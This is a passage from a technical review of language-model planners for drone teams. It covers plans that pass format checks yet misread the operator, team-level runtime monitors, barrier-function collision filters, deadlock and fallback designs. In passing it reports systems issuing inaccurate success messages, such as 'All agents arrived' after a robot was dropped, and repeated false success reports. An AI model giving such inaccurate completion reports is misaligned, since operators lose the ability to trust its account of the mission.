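| Li and Zhou | 5 Crazyflies | Indoors | A separation check, up to three new attempts, then the drone stays put |
| Schuck and colleagues | Up to 20 Crazyflies | Motion-capture arena | Software corrects all the paths before take-off |

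#### Two drones searching a room

The DroneCATS flights come closest to task allocation. Three music stands in a room held sheets with small printed numbers, and four chairs displayed possible totals. Two drones had to read all three numbers, and one then had to fly to the chair showing their sum. A commander model received the pictures from both drones and wrote an order for each. In each drone's control loop, a second model turned that drone's order into individual moves.

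Three models each commanded six flights. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in five, Claude Opus 5 in three and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B in one. Of the nine failures, five came from not finding or reading all the numbers and three from misreading them or adding them wrongly. In the ninth, the commander had the right answer but no drone reached the chair. The commanders therefore failed mostly at gathering information, which an allocator given a complete list of targets would not have to do.

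The safeguards were basic. The controller shortened or stopped a drone's forward movement near its target, but it relied on the model's estimate of the distance. The observer judged whether the drone had arrived. The published settings list no separate check on the distance between the two drones, though this matters less for small aircraft moving at 0.6 metres per second than it would outdoors. Interference between the Tellos' Wi-Fi connections limited the experiment to two drones.

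Giving each drone its own model was probably a good choice. In simulation with four drones, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 93% of episodes as a commander but in only 50% when it controlled all four directly. Direct control required a single reply containing four actions, and the leading models took about 7 seconds to produce one.

Delay also caused failures in a test of 100 real flights with a single drone. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached a visible, stationary target in all five attempts but failed all ten with a target moving at only 0.15 metres per second. It had succeeded in about half of the equivalent simulated flights. A small model trained for drone control responded faster and caught the moving target in five of ten real flights. A model commanding the team can take longer to respond, provided that something faster controls each drone.

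#### Formations and shows

Li and Zhou gave each drone its own language model. Each model proposed a formation for the whole team, and drones adopted the proposal of the neighbour with the most drones within radio range. Each model then chose its drone's positions, one short move at a time.

Fixed software checked whether any two drones would come too close. If so, it prompted the model for the drone nearer its goal to propose another position. After three unsuccessful attempts, that drone stayed where it was. This fallback is reasonable but doesn't guarantee separation, because the other drone's path might run through the waiting one, and the published procedure does not check the paths again. The hardware test was a proof of concept that left out the models' real response time, so it cannot show whether the method would be fast enough in use.

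Schuck and colleagues flew the largest group, but their drones performed to music and had no tasks to divide. GPT-4 chose the movements, and an optimiser changed any paths that would make drones collide or exceed their limits. The optimiser could run in real time for swarms of this size, but the team computed everything beforehand to avoid delays. During the show, a motion-capture system tracked the drones, which stayed within about 5 centimetres of their planned paths on average.

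The format of the plan made a large difference as the group grew. When GPT-4 wrote coordinates for every drone, about half of its plans for ten drones were usable, and fewer than a fifth of its plans for 50 were. When it chose from 12 ready-made movements, such as a spiral or a wave, and could correct its mistakes twice, 85% to 100% of its plans were usable, even for 200 simulated drones. Newer models would probably write better coordinates, but a ready-made search pattern for each sector would still give a team planner the same advantage.

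*Swarm-GPT* (Jiao, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier version of the system performed at three live public events. A show is a good first use for this approach because the organisers can inspect every path in advance and nothing needs replanning.

#### Outdoor work

*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish project's prototype for search and rescue, firefighting and monitoring industrial sites. One language-model agent interprets the operator's request, another finds places on the map, and a third selects drones and prepares their movements. The operator previews and approves every movement request before the drones act on it.

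Merritt and colleagues state that the prototype has controlled ground and air vehicles live, but they don't report how many drones, flights or failures there were, and the deployment they cite used a ground vehicle. The design may well work with a team of drones, but this evidence doesn't show how often it does.

The outdoor flights with published details each used one drone. Besides the no-fly-zone patrol described earlier, *Skypilot* (2025) flew a drone over a 20-by-20-metre field. Its model gave each quarter of the field a different task, such as a detailed search or a quick crossing. A team planner could assign those quarters to four drones, but it would also have to keep the drones apart and decide what to do if one failed.

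No model in these hardware tests had to divide work among drones with different batteries and cameras, or reassign a lost drone's tasks. Several groups plan to move from simulation to hardware. *SkySim*'s planned next step is to fly Crazyflies, which will be subject to sensor noise. Sautenkov and colleagues, whose drones found the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions, intend to fly physical multirotors. They also plan to compare spoken or written instructions with setting waypoints by hand, measuring how long operators take and how many errors they notice.

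## What can pass every check and still be wrong?

Suppose the operator of the three drones in the earlier example says, "Survey sector 1 with the thermal camera and sector 2 as well, then sector 3." The operator wants thermal pictures of sectors 1 and 2, but "as well" could also mean only that sector 2 needs a survey too. Using the second meaning, the model records "any camera" for sector 2, then assigns drone B to sector 1, C to sector 2 and A to sector 3.

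This plan passes every check. The format is valid, every name exists and each sector has one drone. B has the thermal camera that sector 1 needs. B uses 960 of its 1,080 seconds, C uses 700 of 900 and A uses 500 of 900. If the routes are clear, all three drones land safely, but C brings back ordinary pictures of ground the operator wanted to see in thermal.

An optimiser working from the same record would be no safer, because nothing in the data favours the correct plan, which puts A in sector 2 and C in sector 3. Both plans take 2,160 seconds of flying in total, and A and C have the same endurance. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a planner given the wrong specification will faithfully pursue the wrong task.

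### Format, meaning, feasibility and completion

A plan can have a valid format, be faithful to the request, be physically feasible and end in a completed mission. Tuzov and colleagues separate these properties because none of them guarantees the next:

| The plan is | but not | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In a valid format | Faithful to the request | It sends C to sector 2 without a thermal camera |
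| Faithful to the request | Feasible | The operator asks for A in sector 1, and the plan obeys, but A lacks the battery |
| Feasible | Completed | C has enough battery for sector 3, but its camera fails on the way |

Each property also needs different evidence. Checking faithfulness requires the operator's own words, and checking completion requires observations from the flight.

High scores for valid format can therefore be misleading. In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) trained a small model to write plans for simulated robot swarms. With two examples in the prompt, 98% of its plans had a valid structure and used only permitted actions. One test scenario was to find a target and freeze after reaching it. A plan that froze the robots before they reached the target could pass the same check. Majeed and Majid treat passing the check as necessary, but not as evidence that a plan's meaning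 is correct.

### Twenty robots and a missing one

Tuzov and colleagues studied typed plans for a fleet of twenty simulated ground robots. In one test, models wrote plans for 44 cases, five times each, without any robots moving. For the five model configurations run on the researchers' own computer, 70.0% to 87.3% of the responses passed. The best hosted model reached 95%.

In one case, a plan could pass every check and still send every robot to the wrong place. The checks covered which robots should move and whether they had enough separate goals, but not whether the goals matched the requested coordinates.

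Forcing the models to follow the format didn't reliably help either. Qwen 3.5-4B's pass rate rose from 70.0% to 77.7%, but the larger Qwen 3.5-9B's fell from 87.3% to 19.1%. The serving software may have contributed to the drop, so the result is a reason to test the whole set-up, not a general argument against fixed formats.

In a separate series of simulations, the robots visited places and carried imaginary cargo. All 18 published runs completed their tasks, but the series gives no completion rate, because two of the original runs had stopped after four of their five tasks. Tuzov and colleagues changed the software and replaced those runs with successful repeats.

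Three plans contained the duplicate pickups described earlier, yet all three missions finished, so a completed mission doesn't prove that the plan was right. The completion test also didn't check whether a robot had carried anything. It counted a delivery if the same robot appeared in the pickup zone and later in the drop-off zone. A similar test for drones would count sector 2 as surveyed as soon as drone C flew into it.

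The formation error described earlier, a line abreast instead of a column, got through several stages. The model had placed the followers correctly when the operator first asked, but got it wrong when the operator repeated the request. The plan was valid, the robots assembled, and the software recorded a stable formation. The error showed only on the next move, when the route planner found no path for the group. In an open field, the planner might well have found one, and the robots would have set off in the wrong shape.

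A replan had dropped one robot, so the message "All agents arrived", described earlier, was true only of the robots that remained. The final mission record marked the mission as unsuccessful, but software that acted on the message would have gone ahead without the missing robot. Similarly, some models repeated the false success reports that Ramos Silva and Burke traced to their server.

### When permitted flights add up to a violation

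A team can also break a rule while every drone keeps to its own limits. Suppose at most two drones may be over a hospital landing pad at once. Three drones have permission to enter, and the software on each one checks only that drone's position. If all three enter together, every check passes even though the team has broken the rule.

In symbols, let z_i(t) = 1 when drone i is in the zone at time t, and 0 otherwise. The rule is

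Σ_i z_i(t) ≤ 2

Each drone can stay within its own limit while the team exceeds a shared one, and no drone can calculate the team's total from its own data. For example, four drones that each send 300 bytes of radio traffic stay within an individual limit of 500 but together exceed a team limit of 900. Drones can also overlap at a landing pad. A check of their timed paths might find this before take-off, but a late launch or a replan can create a new overlap in flight.

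*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-tier monitor for rules like these. Software on each drone or ground robot checks the machine against its own limits, such as restricted areas and permitted sensors. A coordinator for each squad combines its members' reports and checks things like how many are in a zone or whether two have the same task. A mission monitor then checks the rules that apply to the whole team. When it detects a violation, it lists the machines and reports involved, so the operator knows which drones to move.

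#### When reports go missing

The mission monitor depends on reports that may never arrive. If the radio link loses the third drone's entry report, the monitor's count of drones over the landing pad stays at two, and a simple monitor would report no violation.

Kekatos and colleagues avoid this by numbering the reports, so a gap in the sequence reveals a lost report. A clock on the mission server also lets the monitor detect when a drone has stopped reporting altogether. In either case, the monitor changes "no violation" to "unknown". If the missing report arrives later, the monitor can replace "unknown" with a definite answer.

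A violation verdict normally remains correct even when reports are missing. If the monitor has already counted three drones entering together and that breaks the rule, a report of a fourth cannot make the entry legal. Kekatos and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a rule that a drone may enter a zone only with prior authorisation, but this seems doubtful. If the authorisation message is lost, a permitted entry will look like a violation, so "unknown" would be the safer verdict there too.

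In one study, researchers simulated six mission-wide violations under three conditions: every report arriving, one report lost and one machine silent. Checks on the individual machines missed the violation in all 18 cases. A central monitor that ignored missing evidence wrongly gave the all-clear in nine. A new monitor returned "unknown" in those nine cases and never gave a false all-clear.

A separate run with four simulated copters on ArduPilot produced the same verdicts as the simpler simulation. But the researchers planted the violations and knew the right answers, so the perfect score doesn't show how accurate the verdicts would be in the field.

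Designers also have to choose how long a drone can stay silent before the monitor treats its reports as missing. With a limit of 2 seconds, ordinary radio delays caused about 2.9 false warnings per mission. A limit of 5 seconds reduced these to about 0.5 per mission. A limit of 10 seconds eliminated them, but the monitor then took about 9 seconds to detect a silent drone, which would travel 90 metres in that time at 10 metres per second.

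The monitor can enforce only written rules, and its basic version relies on the machines' own reports about themselves. If the rule for sector 2 required only that some drone observe it, C's flight would pass the monitor's checks.

### How often do translations go wrong?

The error in sector 2 arose when the model turned a sentence into a record. Format checks catch few errors of this kind. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies 137 errors in failed translations. The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement, and only two were syntax errors.

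*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) uses the term "silent failures" for formulas that are valid but wrong. In one aerospace example, a navigation system had to produce an output eventually, but GPT-4o left out "eventually", so the formula required the output at once. For a drone that has to photograph any smoke it detects, the correct rule would be

G(smoke → F photo)

Here G means "always" and F means "eventually". Without the F, the photograph would have to exist at the moment of detection, and the checker would reject a good plan.

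Error rates for translating instructions into formal logic vary widely. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 twenty examples and asked it to translate instructions into signal temporal logic. About 48% of the model's formulas did not match the reference answers. A much smaller model, trained to translate into a logic for spatial relations, had an error rate of about 15%.

The 48% probably overstates how often GPT-5.2 misunderstood the instructions. The benchmark pairs 114 of its instructions with conflicting reference answers, so the model could interpret an instruction reasonably and still be marked wrong. Newer models would probably score better, but no model can tell from an ambiguous sentence alone which meaning the operator intended.

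### Reading the task back to the operator

The obvious remedy is to show the operator the interpreted task before take-off. The operator has a fair chance of noticing the mistake in a line such as "Sector 2: any camera", but people are surprisingly bad at spotting mistakes in more complicated material.

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) asked 62 people whether sets of movement rules would always let a team win a simple capture-the-flag game. Participants chose from three possible answers and were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve rules that would allow the team to lose. Translating the rules from symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although many participants preferred it. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were just as confident when they were wrong.

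Hurley, Paleja and colleagues ran a similar test in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), with 55 people and only two possible answers. Average accuracy was 65%. Some participants had to draw example routes before answering, which should have helped them find a route that obeyed the rules but lost the game. They scored 66% or 67%, compared with 62% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

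Both tasks were harder than reading a list of sectors and cameras, because participants had to consider every route that the rules allowed. The results are a good reason not to show operators a formula or a word-for-word translation of one. They are weaker evidence against a short summary, but the tendency to approve is still worrying, because an operator in a hurry may accept a tidy summary without reading it closely.

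Asking the operator to choose between specifications may work better than asking them to approve one. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which is right, though they did not test this. In the example, the operator would choose between "thermal for sectors 1 and 2" and "thermal for sector 1 only". *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a translation method that preserves the ambiguity in an instruction, and this method could supply the options.

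Software can also do a version of the read-back. Wang and colleagues had one model turn each formula back into English and another compare the result with the original instruction. This method rated a wrong translation as more suspicious than a correct one 63% of the time for signal temporal logic and 87% of the time for the spatial logic, compared with 50% for guessing. Translating each instruction five times and measuring how much the translations agreed did about as well, and combining the two methods raised the rates to 71% and 92%.

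Agreement alone is poor evidence that a translation is right. When the repeated translations into signal temporal logic agreed, 37.5% were still wrong.

The system can also decline to return a translation. Wang and colleagues set it to accept wrong formulas for at most 10% of all instructions on average. It then accepted formulas for about 35% of the signal temporal logic instructions and 89% of those for the spatial logic. Since the 10% limit also counts the instructions it declined, nearly three in ten of the accepted signal temporal logic formulas could still be wrong. The method can help decide which requests need a closer look, but it is too weak to approve a mission on its own.

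### Comparing the plan with the original request

Tuzov and colleagues recommend comparing the final assignments, goals and reported results with the operator's original command. Comparing them with the model's record of that command would not reveal the error, because C's flight to sector 2 matches the record.

They also suggest reporting separately which robots the operator requested and which ones the system planned for, skipped or detected arriving. If a replan dropped drone C, the requested list would still contain A, B and C but the arrived list only A and B, a difference that a few lines of code could find.

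The comparison has to allow for harmless changes. In one simulation, two deliveries had the same destination, so a fixed rule moved each robot's goal by 0.75 metres, keeping both inside the delivery zone. Moving a drone's waypoint slightly within its sector might also be harmless, but replacing its thermal camera would not be.

The language model that wrote a plan is a poor choice for checking it against the request. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study using questions about medical images, found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even though they weren't told where it came from.

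Checking with a different model helps, but that model may misread the sentence in the same way. On one set of multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random.

### A specification from another source

Another option is to have separate models write the plan and the specification, as Zuzuárregui and Carpin did for their farm robot. This can expose an ambiguous request. One instruction called for two carbon dioxide readings "of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings of each tree, one of each, or two taken between them. If the plan and the specification are based on different interpretations, the check will fail and somebody can look into it.

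But the disagreement doesn't show which reading is right. Zuzuárregui and Carpin's system first treats the specification as the source of the error, and revises the plan only if the specification has already passed its own review. If both models misread the request in the same way, no disagreement will appear.

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the result that most of the programs agree on. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had interpreted ambiguous parts of the specification in the same way. However, later work by Hatton, cited in *N-Version Programming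 with Coding Agents* (2026), showed that extra versions can improve reliability even when their failures are not independent.

A specification that doesn't come from the operator's sentence would be more independent. A rescue team could write standing rules in advance, such as requiring a thermal camera for every sector in a night search. The sensor check would then reject C for sector 2, however the model interpreted "as well". After their system planned a row longer than the field, Zuzuárregui and Carpin similarly called for constraints that could apply to every mission.

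Standing rules can't cover every request, such as one for thermal images of a particular sector on an ordinary afternoon. When no rule applies, the best available check is probably to ask the operator to choose between the possible interpretations.

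## What keeps drones apart when the plan is bad?

Drones can end up on a collision course even if their timed paths passed a check before take-off, for example because one meets a headwind. During the flight, another layer of software, between the plan's waypoints and the autopilot, compares the drones' positions many times a second. It corrects any motion that would bring two drones too close, whoever or whatever chose the waypoints. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend the same layering for networked machines in general, with a slow language model above a fast conventional controller.

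This layer often includes a safety filter, an algorithm that changes a commanded motion as little as needed to keep it safe.

### A safety filter for two drones

Let p₁ and p₂ be the drones' positions, v₁ and v₂ their velocities, and D the smallest distance allowed between them. Define

h = ‖p₁ − p₂‖² − D²

This number is positive when the drones are far enough apart, zero when they are exactly D apart and negative when they are too close. Its rate of change is

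dh/dt = 2(p₁ − p₂) · (v₁ − v₂)

The dot product picks out the part of the relative motion that lies along the line between the drones. The filter then requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Drones that are far apart have a large h and may approach each other quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted rate of approach, and at h = 0 they may not get any closer. If h starts positive, it always stays at or above h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. Engineers call a function used in this way a control barrier function.

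Many pairs of velocities satisfy the rule, so the filter picks the pair closest to the commanded one by minimising the sum of the squared changes to v₁ and v₂. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) splits the rule equally between the two robots, so that each can solve its own half.

Suppose two drones fly head-on at 6 metres per second each, with D = 5 metres and α = 1 per second. At a separation of s metres, the rule limits their closing speed to α(s² − D²)/(2s):

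| Separation | h | Closing speed allowed | Speed of each drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 875 | 14.6 m/s | 6 m/s (unchanged) |
| 25 m | 600 | 12 m/s | 6 m/s (unchanged) |
| 20 m | 375 | 9.4 m/s | 4.7 m/s |
| 10 m | 75 | 3.8 m/s | 1.9 m/s |
| 5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter does nothing until the drones are 25 metres apart, then slows them more and more. Doubling α to 2 would delay the braking until they were about 14 metres apart, but each drone would have to brake at 6.8 m/s² instead of 3.1 m/s².

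A low α can also make the filter intervene unnecessarily. If the same two drones were on parallel tracks 10 metres apart, they would pass safely without the filter. With α = 1 it would still intervene as they approached, but not with α = 2.

The calculation also assumes that the positions are accurate. If each drone's position could be wrong by 2 metres, the designer would have to set D to 9 metres to guarantee a real separation of 5 metres.

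### Drones that stop and stay stopped

The two drones in the example avoid colliding but never get past each other. Five seconds after the filter first acts, they are 5.4 metres apart and closing at less than 0.4 metres per second. They end up hovering face to face in a deadlock, where the safe command is to stay put even though the drones have not reached their goals.

Grover and colleagues proved that two robots using their collision-avoidance filter always get stuck if they start on the line through their goals and each goal lies beyond the other robot. Making one robot more aggressive does not help. The filter pushes the robots apart along the line between them, and their goals lie on that same line, so nothing pushes either robot sideways. Three real ground robots also got stuck this way and stayed stuck until a person intervened.

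A gust of wind would probably free two real drones, but Grover and colleagues point out that robots freed by small disturbances can get stuck again. They designed a controller that provably gets robots out of deadlock and demonstrated it with two and three robots. In *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the filter considering only the present moment. Their version looks ahead and calculates an escape velocity for robots that block each other.

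A language model can also help here. In *Foundation Models to the Rescue*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated teams of 5 to 50 robots that had to avoid collisions and stay within radio range of each other. Because of the radio requirement, one stuck robot could hold up the whole team. With the safe motion controller alone, no robot reached its goal in any of the test environments, some of which the researchers designed to cause deadlock.

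When the robots' average speed dropped while they were still far from their goals, the software prompted a language model for waypoints to lead the team out. In small teams, the model also chose the leader. In complex environments, more robots reached their goals in the time allowed than with a planner based on A\*. The motion controller still handled collision avoidance, so a bad suggestion would waste time but should not cause a crash. This seems a good use of a slow planner, because robots that have already stopped lose little by waiting a few seconds.

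### When no safe command exists

The filter above chooses velocities, so it can always satisfy the rule by stopping the drones if they are at least D apart. But real drones cannot stop instantly, and a filter that has to choose accelerations within a drone's limits may have no safe command available.

Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, measured this with one simulated quadrotor and three round obstacles. The filter uses the same kind of h, with an obstacle in place of the second drone. Because acceleration affects h only through its second derivative, the rule becomes

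d²h/dt² + 4 dh/dt + 4h ≥ 0

The planned path was deliberately set to run through the safety zones around the obstacles. When the drone could accelerate at up to 0.75 metres per second squared along each axis, the filter always found a solution and the drone stayed outside the zones. When the limit was 0.5 metres per second squared, the filter found no solution at 352 recorded moments. The simulation then used the original command, reduced to the acceleration limit, and the drone's centre went about 0.7 metres inside an obstacle.

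That failed run also had the smallest average tracking error of the runs with different acceleration limits, because the drone kept to its planned path instead of avoiding the obstacles. A team that chose the limit by tracking error alone would have picked the setting used in the run that crashed.

Crowding can cause the same problem. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, a 2016 paper on robots with different capabilities, warns that the rules for several neighbours can conflict and leave the optimisation without a solution. For example, braking for the drone ahead may bring a drone too close to the one behind.

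One remedy is to let the optimisation break the rule slightly, with a penalty for doing so. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) do this in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, and enlarge the safety margin so that the robots still keep the distance they need. Their controller also includes preferences about which robot should give way, and they derive conditions under which deadlock cannot occur. They tested it on simulated robots crossing in narrow corridors. This is an easier problem than open air because each robot only has to choose its speed.

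### Three designs compared

Language-model drone systems use several kinds of motion layer. SwarmGPT, the choreography system by Schuck and colleagues, optimises the drones' paths. *SkySim* uses an artificial potential field, which treats waypoints as attracting each drone and neighbouring drones as repelling it. Other systems use model predictive control, which optimises a short future path, carries out the first step and then repeats the process from the drone's new position. *Efficient Collision-Avoidance Constraints for Ellipsoidal Obstacles in Optimal Control* (2025) reports a flight test of model predictive control without a language model.

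| Design | Updates per second | Computation | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path optimisation, Schuck and colleagues | 8 | 2.9 ms per drone with 10 drones, 23.1 ms with 200 | Up to 200 simulated and 20 real drones |
| Potential field, *SkySim* | 20 | A few sums per pair of drones | 3, 10 and 30 simulated drones |
| Predictive control, *Efficient Collision-Avoidance Constraints for Ellipsoidal Obstacles in Optimal Control* | 50 | At most 5.6 ms | One real drone and one obstacle |

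#### SwarmGPT's path optimisation

SwarmGPT's filter is a form of predictive control. It calculates each drone's path by solving a separate optimisation problem, in which the neighbours are assumed to follow the paths calculated for them one step earlier. The path must stay within the drone's top speed, the thrust of its motors and the edges of the arena. It also keeps an egg-shaped space around each drone clear, partly because the air from one drone's propellers can destabilise another.

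The method builds on *AMSwarm* (2023), which avoids the cautious approximations that earlier planners used to make such problems solvable. The problems are separate, so a central computer can solve them in parallel. Solving 200 of them one after another, at 23.1 milliseconds each, would take 4.6 seconds, far too long for eight updates a second.

The filter prevented collisions that the unfiltered choreographies would have caused. It also changed the paths less when the plan was better. In shows with 20 drones, it moved the paths by an average of 8.5 centimetres when GPT-4 chose ready-made movements and 23 centimetres when GPT-4 wrote coordinates.

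Its main weakness is that an infeasible plan may prevent the optimisation from settling on a solution. A plan requires the drones to be at particular places at particular times, which can take more than their motors can deliver. This risk and the need to avoid delays were the two reasons the paths were calculated before each real show. A search team that has to replan in the air cannot calculate all its paths in advance.

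#### SkySim's potential field

Potential fields have been popular in robotics for decades because they are simple and fast, but they need careful tuning. In *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot that had to pass two obstacles. With a potential field, the robot reached its goal when the repulsion began 1 metre or 0.25 metres from an obstacle. At 0.5 metres it got stuck where the forces cancelled, and at 0.1 metres it began to oscillate. A barrier filter got the robot to its goal with every setting they tried. They also tested both methods on a real quadrotor and again preferred the barrier filter.

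*SkySim* gives each drone a velocity towards its waypoint of 1 metre per second for every metre left to travel. If a neighbour comes within 0.8 metres, the controller adds a velocity away from it of 2 metres per second for every metre the gap is under 0.8 metres. It then caps the combined velocity at 0.5 metres per second.

No drones collided in the published tests. In one test, all ten drones had to converge on a single point, and in another, each had to swap places with the drone opposite. The simulator supplied perfect positions, so these results don't show how the controller would perform with sensor errors.

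The formula also allows two kinds of failure. If two drones have the same waypoint, attraction and repulsion balance when they are 0.64 metres apart, and both stop short. That is harmless unless the mission needed one of them to arrive. The more serious failure occurs when two drones meet exactly head-on and each still has 3 metres to go beyond the other. The attraction is 3 metres per second, but the repulsion from one neighbour cannot exceed 1.6 (2 × 0.8), so by this formula they would fly into each other at the capped speed.

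Slight differences in position would usually push such drones sideways, and in a crowd the repulsion from several neighbours adds up, which may be why the swap test succeeded. Still, the controller only balances safety against progress, whereas a barrier filter requires every command to be safe. *SkySim* reports that its drones can get stuck and lists predictive control as a planned improvement.

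#### Predictive control with a language model

Predictive control can begin a turn before an obstacle is close, which makes it less likely to get stuck than a controller that only reacts. But it needs more computation and an accurate model of the drone, and it can also be left with no solution. A short look-ahead can miss a dead end just beyond it.

*LLM-Guided Distributed Model Predictive Control for Decentralized UAV Formations* (Ahmed, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small language model to turn commands into drone assignments and formations. Each simulated drone then ran its own model predictive controller to keep formation and avoid collisions. In *LLM-Land* (2025), the language model also contributes to safety by judging where a moving obstacle near the landing site is likely to go and marking that region as unsafe. The controller then plans a landing that stays out of the region.

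For an outdoor team, predictive control on each drone looks like the most promising of the three approaches, provided that the drones have a safe fallback when the optimisation fails. But there is still little evidence for it from tests with several real drones and a language-model planner. SwarmGPT comes closest, in an arena where cameras track every drone.

### A correct warning and a collision

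A 2026 master's thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington shows what can happen without this layer. In its simulations, a language model controlled one PX4 quadrotor by choosing one manoeuvre at a time from a small, verified set. The model also estimated the obstacles' positions, and a predictive controller planned the horizontal motion around those positions.

When the predictive controller was switched off, the drone flew straight towards its target position and touched an obstacle. The language model had declared that obstacle correctly, but without the controller nothing used this information to plan a safe path, so improving the model's perception would not have prevented the collision.

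The controller also depends on the language model if the model is its only source of obstacle data, because it then cannot avoid an obstacle that the model has missed. Sending obstacle data from the drone's own depth sensor straight to the controller would remove this dependence.

The controller treated obstacle avoidance as a soft constraint, which it could violate slightly in exchange for a penalty. This left the drone slightly off target at the end of a manoeuvre, and the language model corrected the error by ordering another manoeuvre. That works for a small positioning error, but a soft constraint protects against collisions less well than a hard one.

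### Safe flights that still fail

Singletary and colleagues gave their real quadrotor a waypoint on the far side of a wall. The safety filter correctly stopped the drone before it hit the wall, but the drone could not complete the flight. Such a filter cannot detect that a waypoint is in the wrong place.

A safety filter won't intervene if nothing is in the way. In the earlier example, drone C flew to sector 2 without the thermal camera that the operator wanted. Its path was clear, so no safety filter would have changed it. A filter also wouldn't detect that a plan had left out sector 3, because it works with positions and velocities and has no list of sectors. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) describes a planner that misclassified a harmless civilian drone as hostile and sent an agent to capture it. A filter that kept the pursuers apart would not have corrected the choice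 of target.

Du and Chan propose treating a language model's mistakes as disturbances of limited size, like gusts of wind. A stable controller then keeps the system close to where it should be, but the possible error grows with the size of the mistake. This helps if the model puts a waypoint 2 metres off, but if it picks a sector 900 metres from the right one, the drone can remain stable and still end up 900 metres from where it should be.

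Avoiding collisions also uses battery power. In one of Rahmadiansah's simulations, steering around a single obstacle roughly quadrupled the control effort, a measure based on the square of the acceleration. The drone didn't necessarily use four times as much energy, since most of a quadrotor's power goes into staying in the air. But detours and waiting also use energy because they add flying time.

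In the working plan for the three drones, B needed 960 of its 1,080 usable seconds for sector 1. If B spent more than two minutes hovering in a deadlock on the way there, it could not finish the survey and get home without using its reserve, even though the motion layer would keep it clear of the other drones. Other software therefore has to repeat the energy check during the flight, using the time and charge that remain.

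## What takes over when a plan is rejected, late or missing?

Drones keep using battery while they wait for a plan, so something has to decide what they do if the language model's plan fails its checks or never arrives. Engineers call whatever takes over the fallback. Four are common, listed here from the mildest to the most drastic:

| Fallback | Typical trigger | What it preserves | How it can fail |
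|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model again | A check rejects the plan, or an action fails | Potentially the whole mission | The model repeats its mistake while the batteries drain |
| Continue the last valid plan | The reply is late, or the link drops | Work already under way | The plan no longer fits the situation |
| Use a conventional allocator | Retries run out, or a drone is lost | Most of the tasks | The task list is wrong, or too few drones remain |
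| Apply a failsafe on each aircraft | Low battery, or no usable plan | The aircraft, but rarely the mission | Several drones converge on one landing site |

A team can use several of these fallbacks at once. Drones one and two may continue their surveys while the model reassigns drone three's work. A drone with an urgent fault, such as a failing motor, should skip the early steps and land without waiting for a new plan.

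### Asking the model again

Asking the model to try again makes sense when it can correct the fault, such as a missing field or the choice of a drone without the right camera. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of producing a valid plan, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). But repeated attempts by the same model at the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

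Retrying helps least when the model has poor information. In *PEACE*, the single-drone system that allows a limited number of new plans, the model gets information about the drone's surroundings only from an object detector. If the detector keeps returning uncertain results, each new plan is based on the same poor information, so getting a better view would help more than making another plan.

A new plan also starts from wherever the old one stopped, so the drone may already be flying when the model orders take-off again. *PEACE* recommends that each tool check and restore its own starting conditions, so that a repeated command does no harm.

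When repeated attempts bring no progress, Agent4Drone, the agent that Zhang and colleagues built for their multi-drone benchmark, records a reason, such as a low battery, a target that no drone has seen or the wrong choice of drone. This record could guide the choice of fallback. For example, an allocator should reassign the task if the wrong drone was chosen, while a drone with a low battery should return home.

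The drone also needs something safe to do while it waits. *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026) uses a finite state machine, a fixed program with a set of flight modes and rules for moving between them. In simulation with one PX4 drone, this program kept the flight stable during the 4 to 7 seconds the model took to answer. Because the drone can wait stably, a designer can choose a better model even if it is slower. In this test, the model that performed best was also the slowest, with an average delay of 5.67 seconds and a peak of 8.36 seconds.

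### Continuing the last valid plan

When a reply is late, the drones can often continue their current task because the waypoints are already on their autopilots. Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated drone kept surveying this way while its controlling program was absent.

Whether the drones can safely continue with the old plan depends on why the system requested a new one. If the operator has added a fourth sector, the old plan is incomplete but still valid. If the authorities have closed the airspace over sector 2, the drone heading there must not continue, but the others can. The system therefore has to rerun the battery, airspace and timing checks on the old plan, separately for each drone.

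The old plan will also run out. Each drone's waypoint list should end with a return or a landing, so that a drone that receives no new plan doesn't hover at the end of its survey until its battery is empty.

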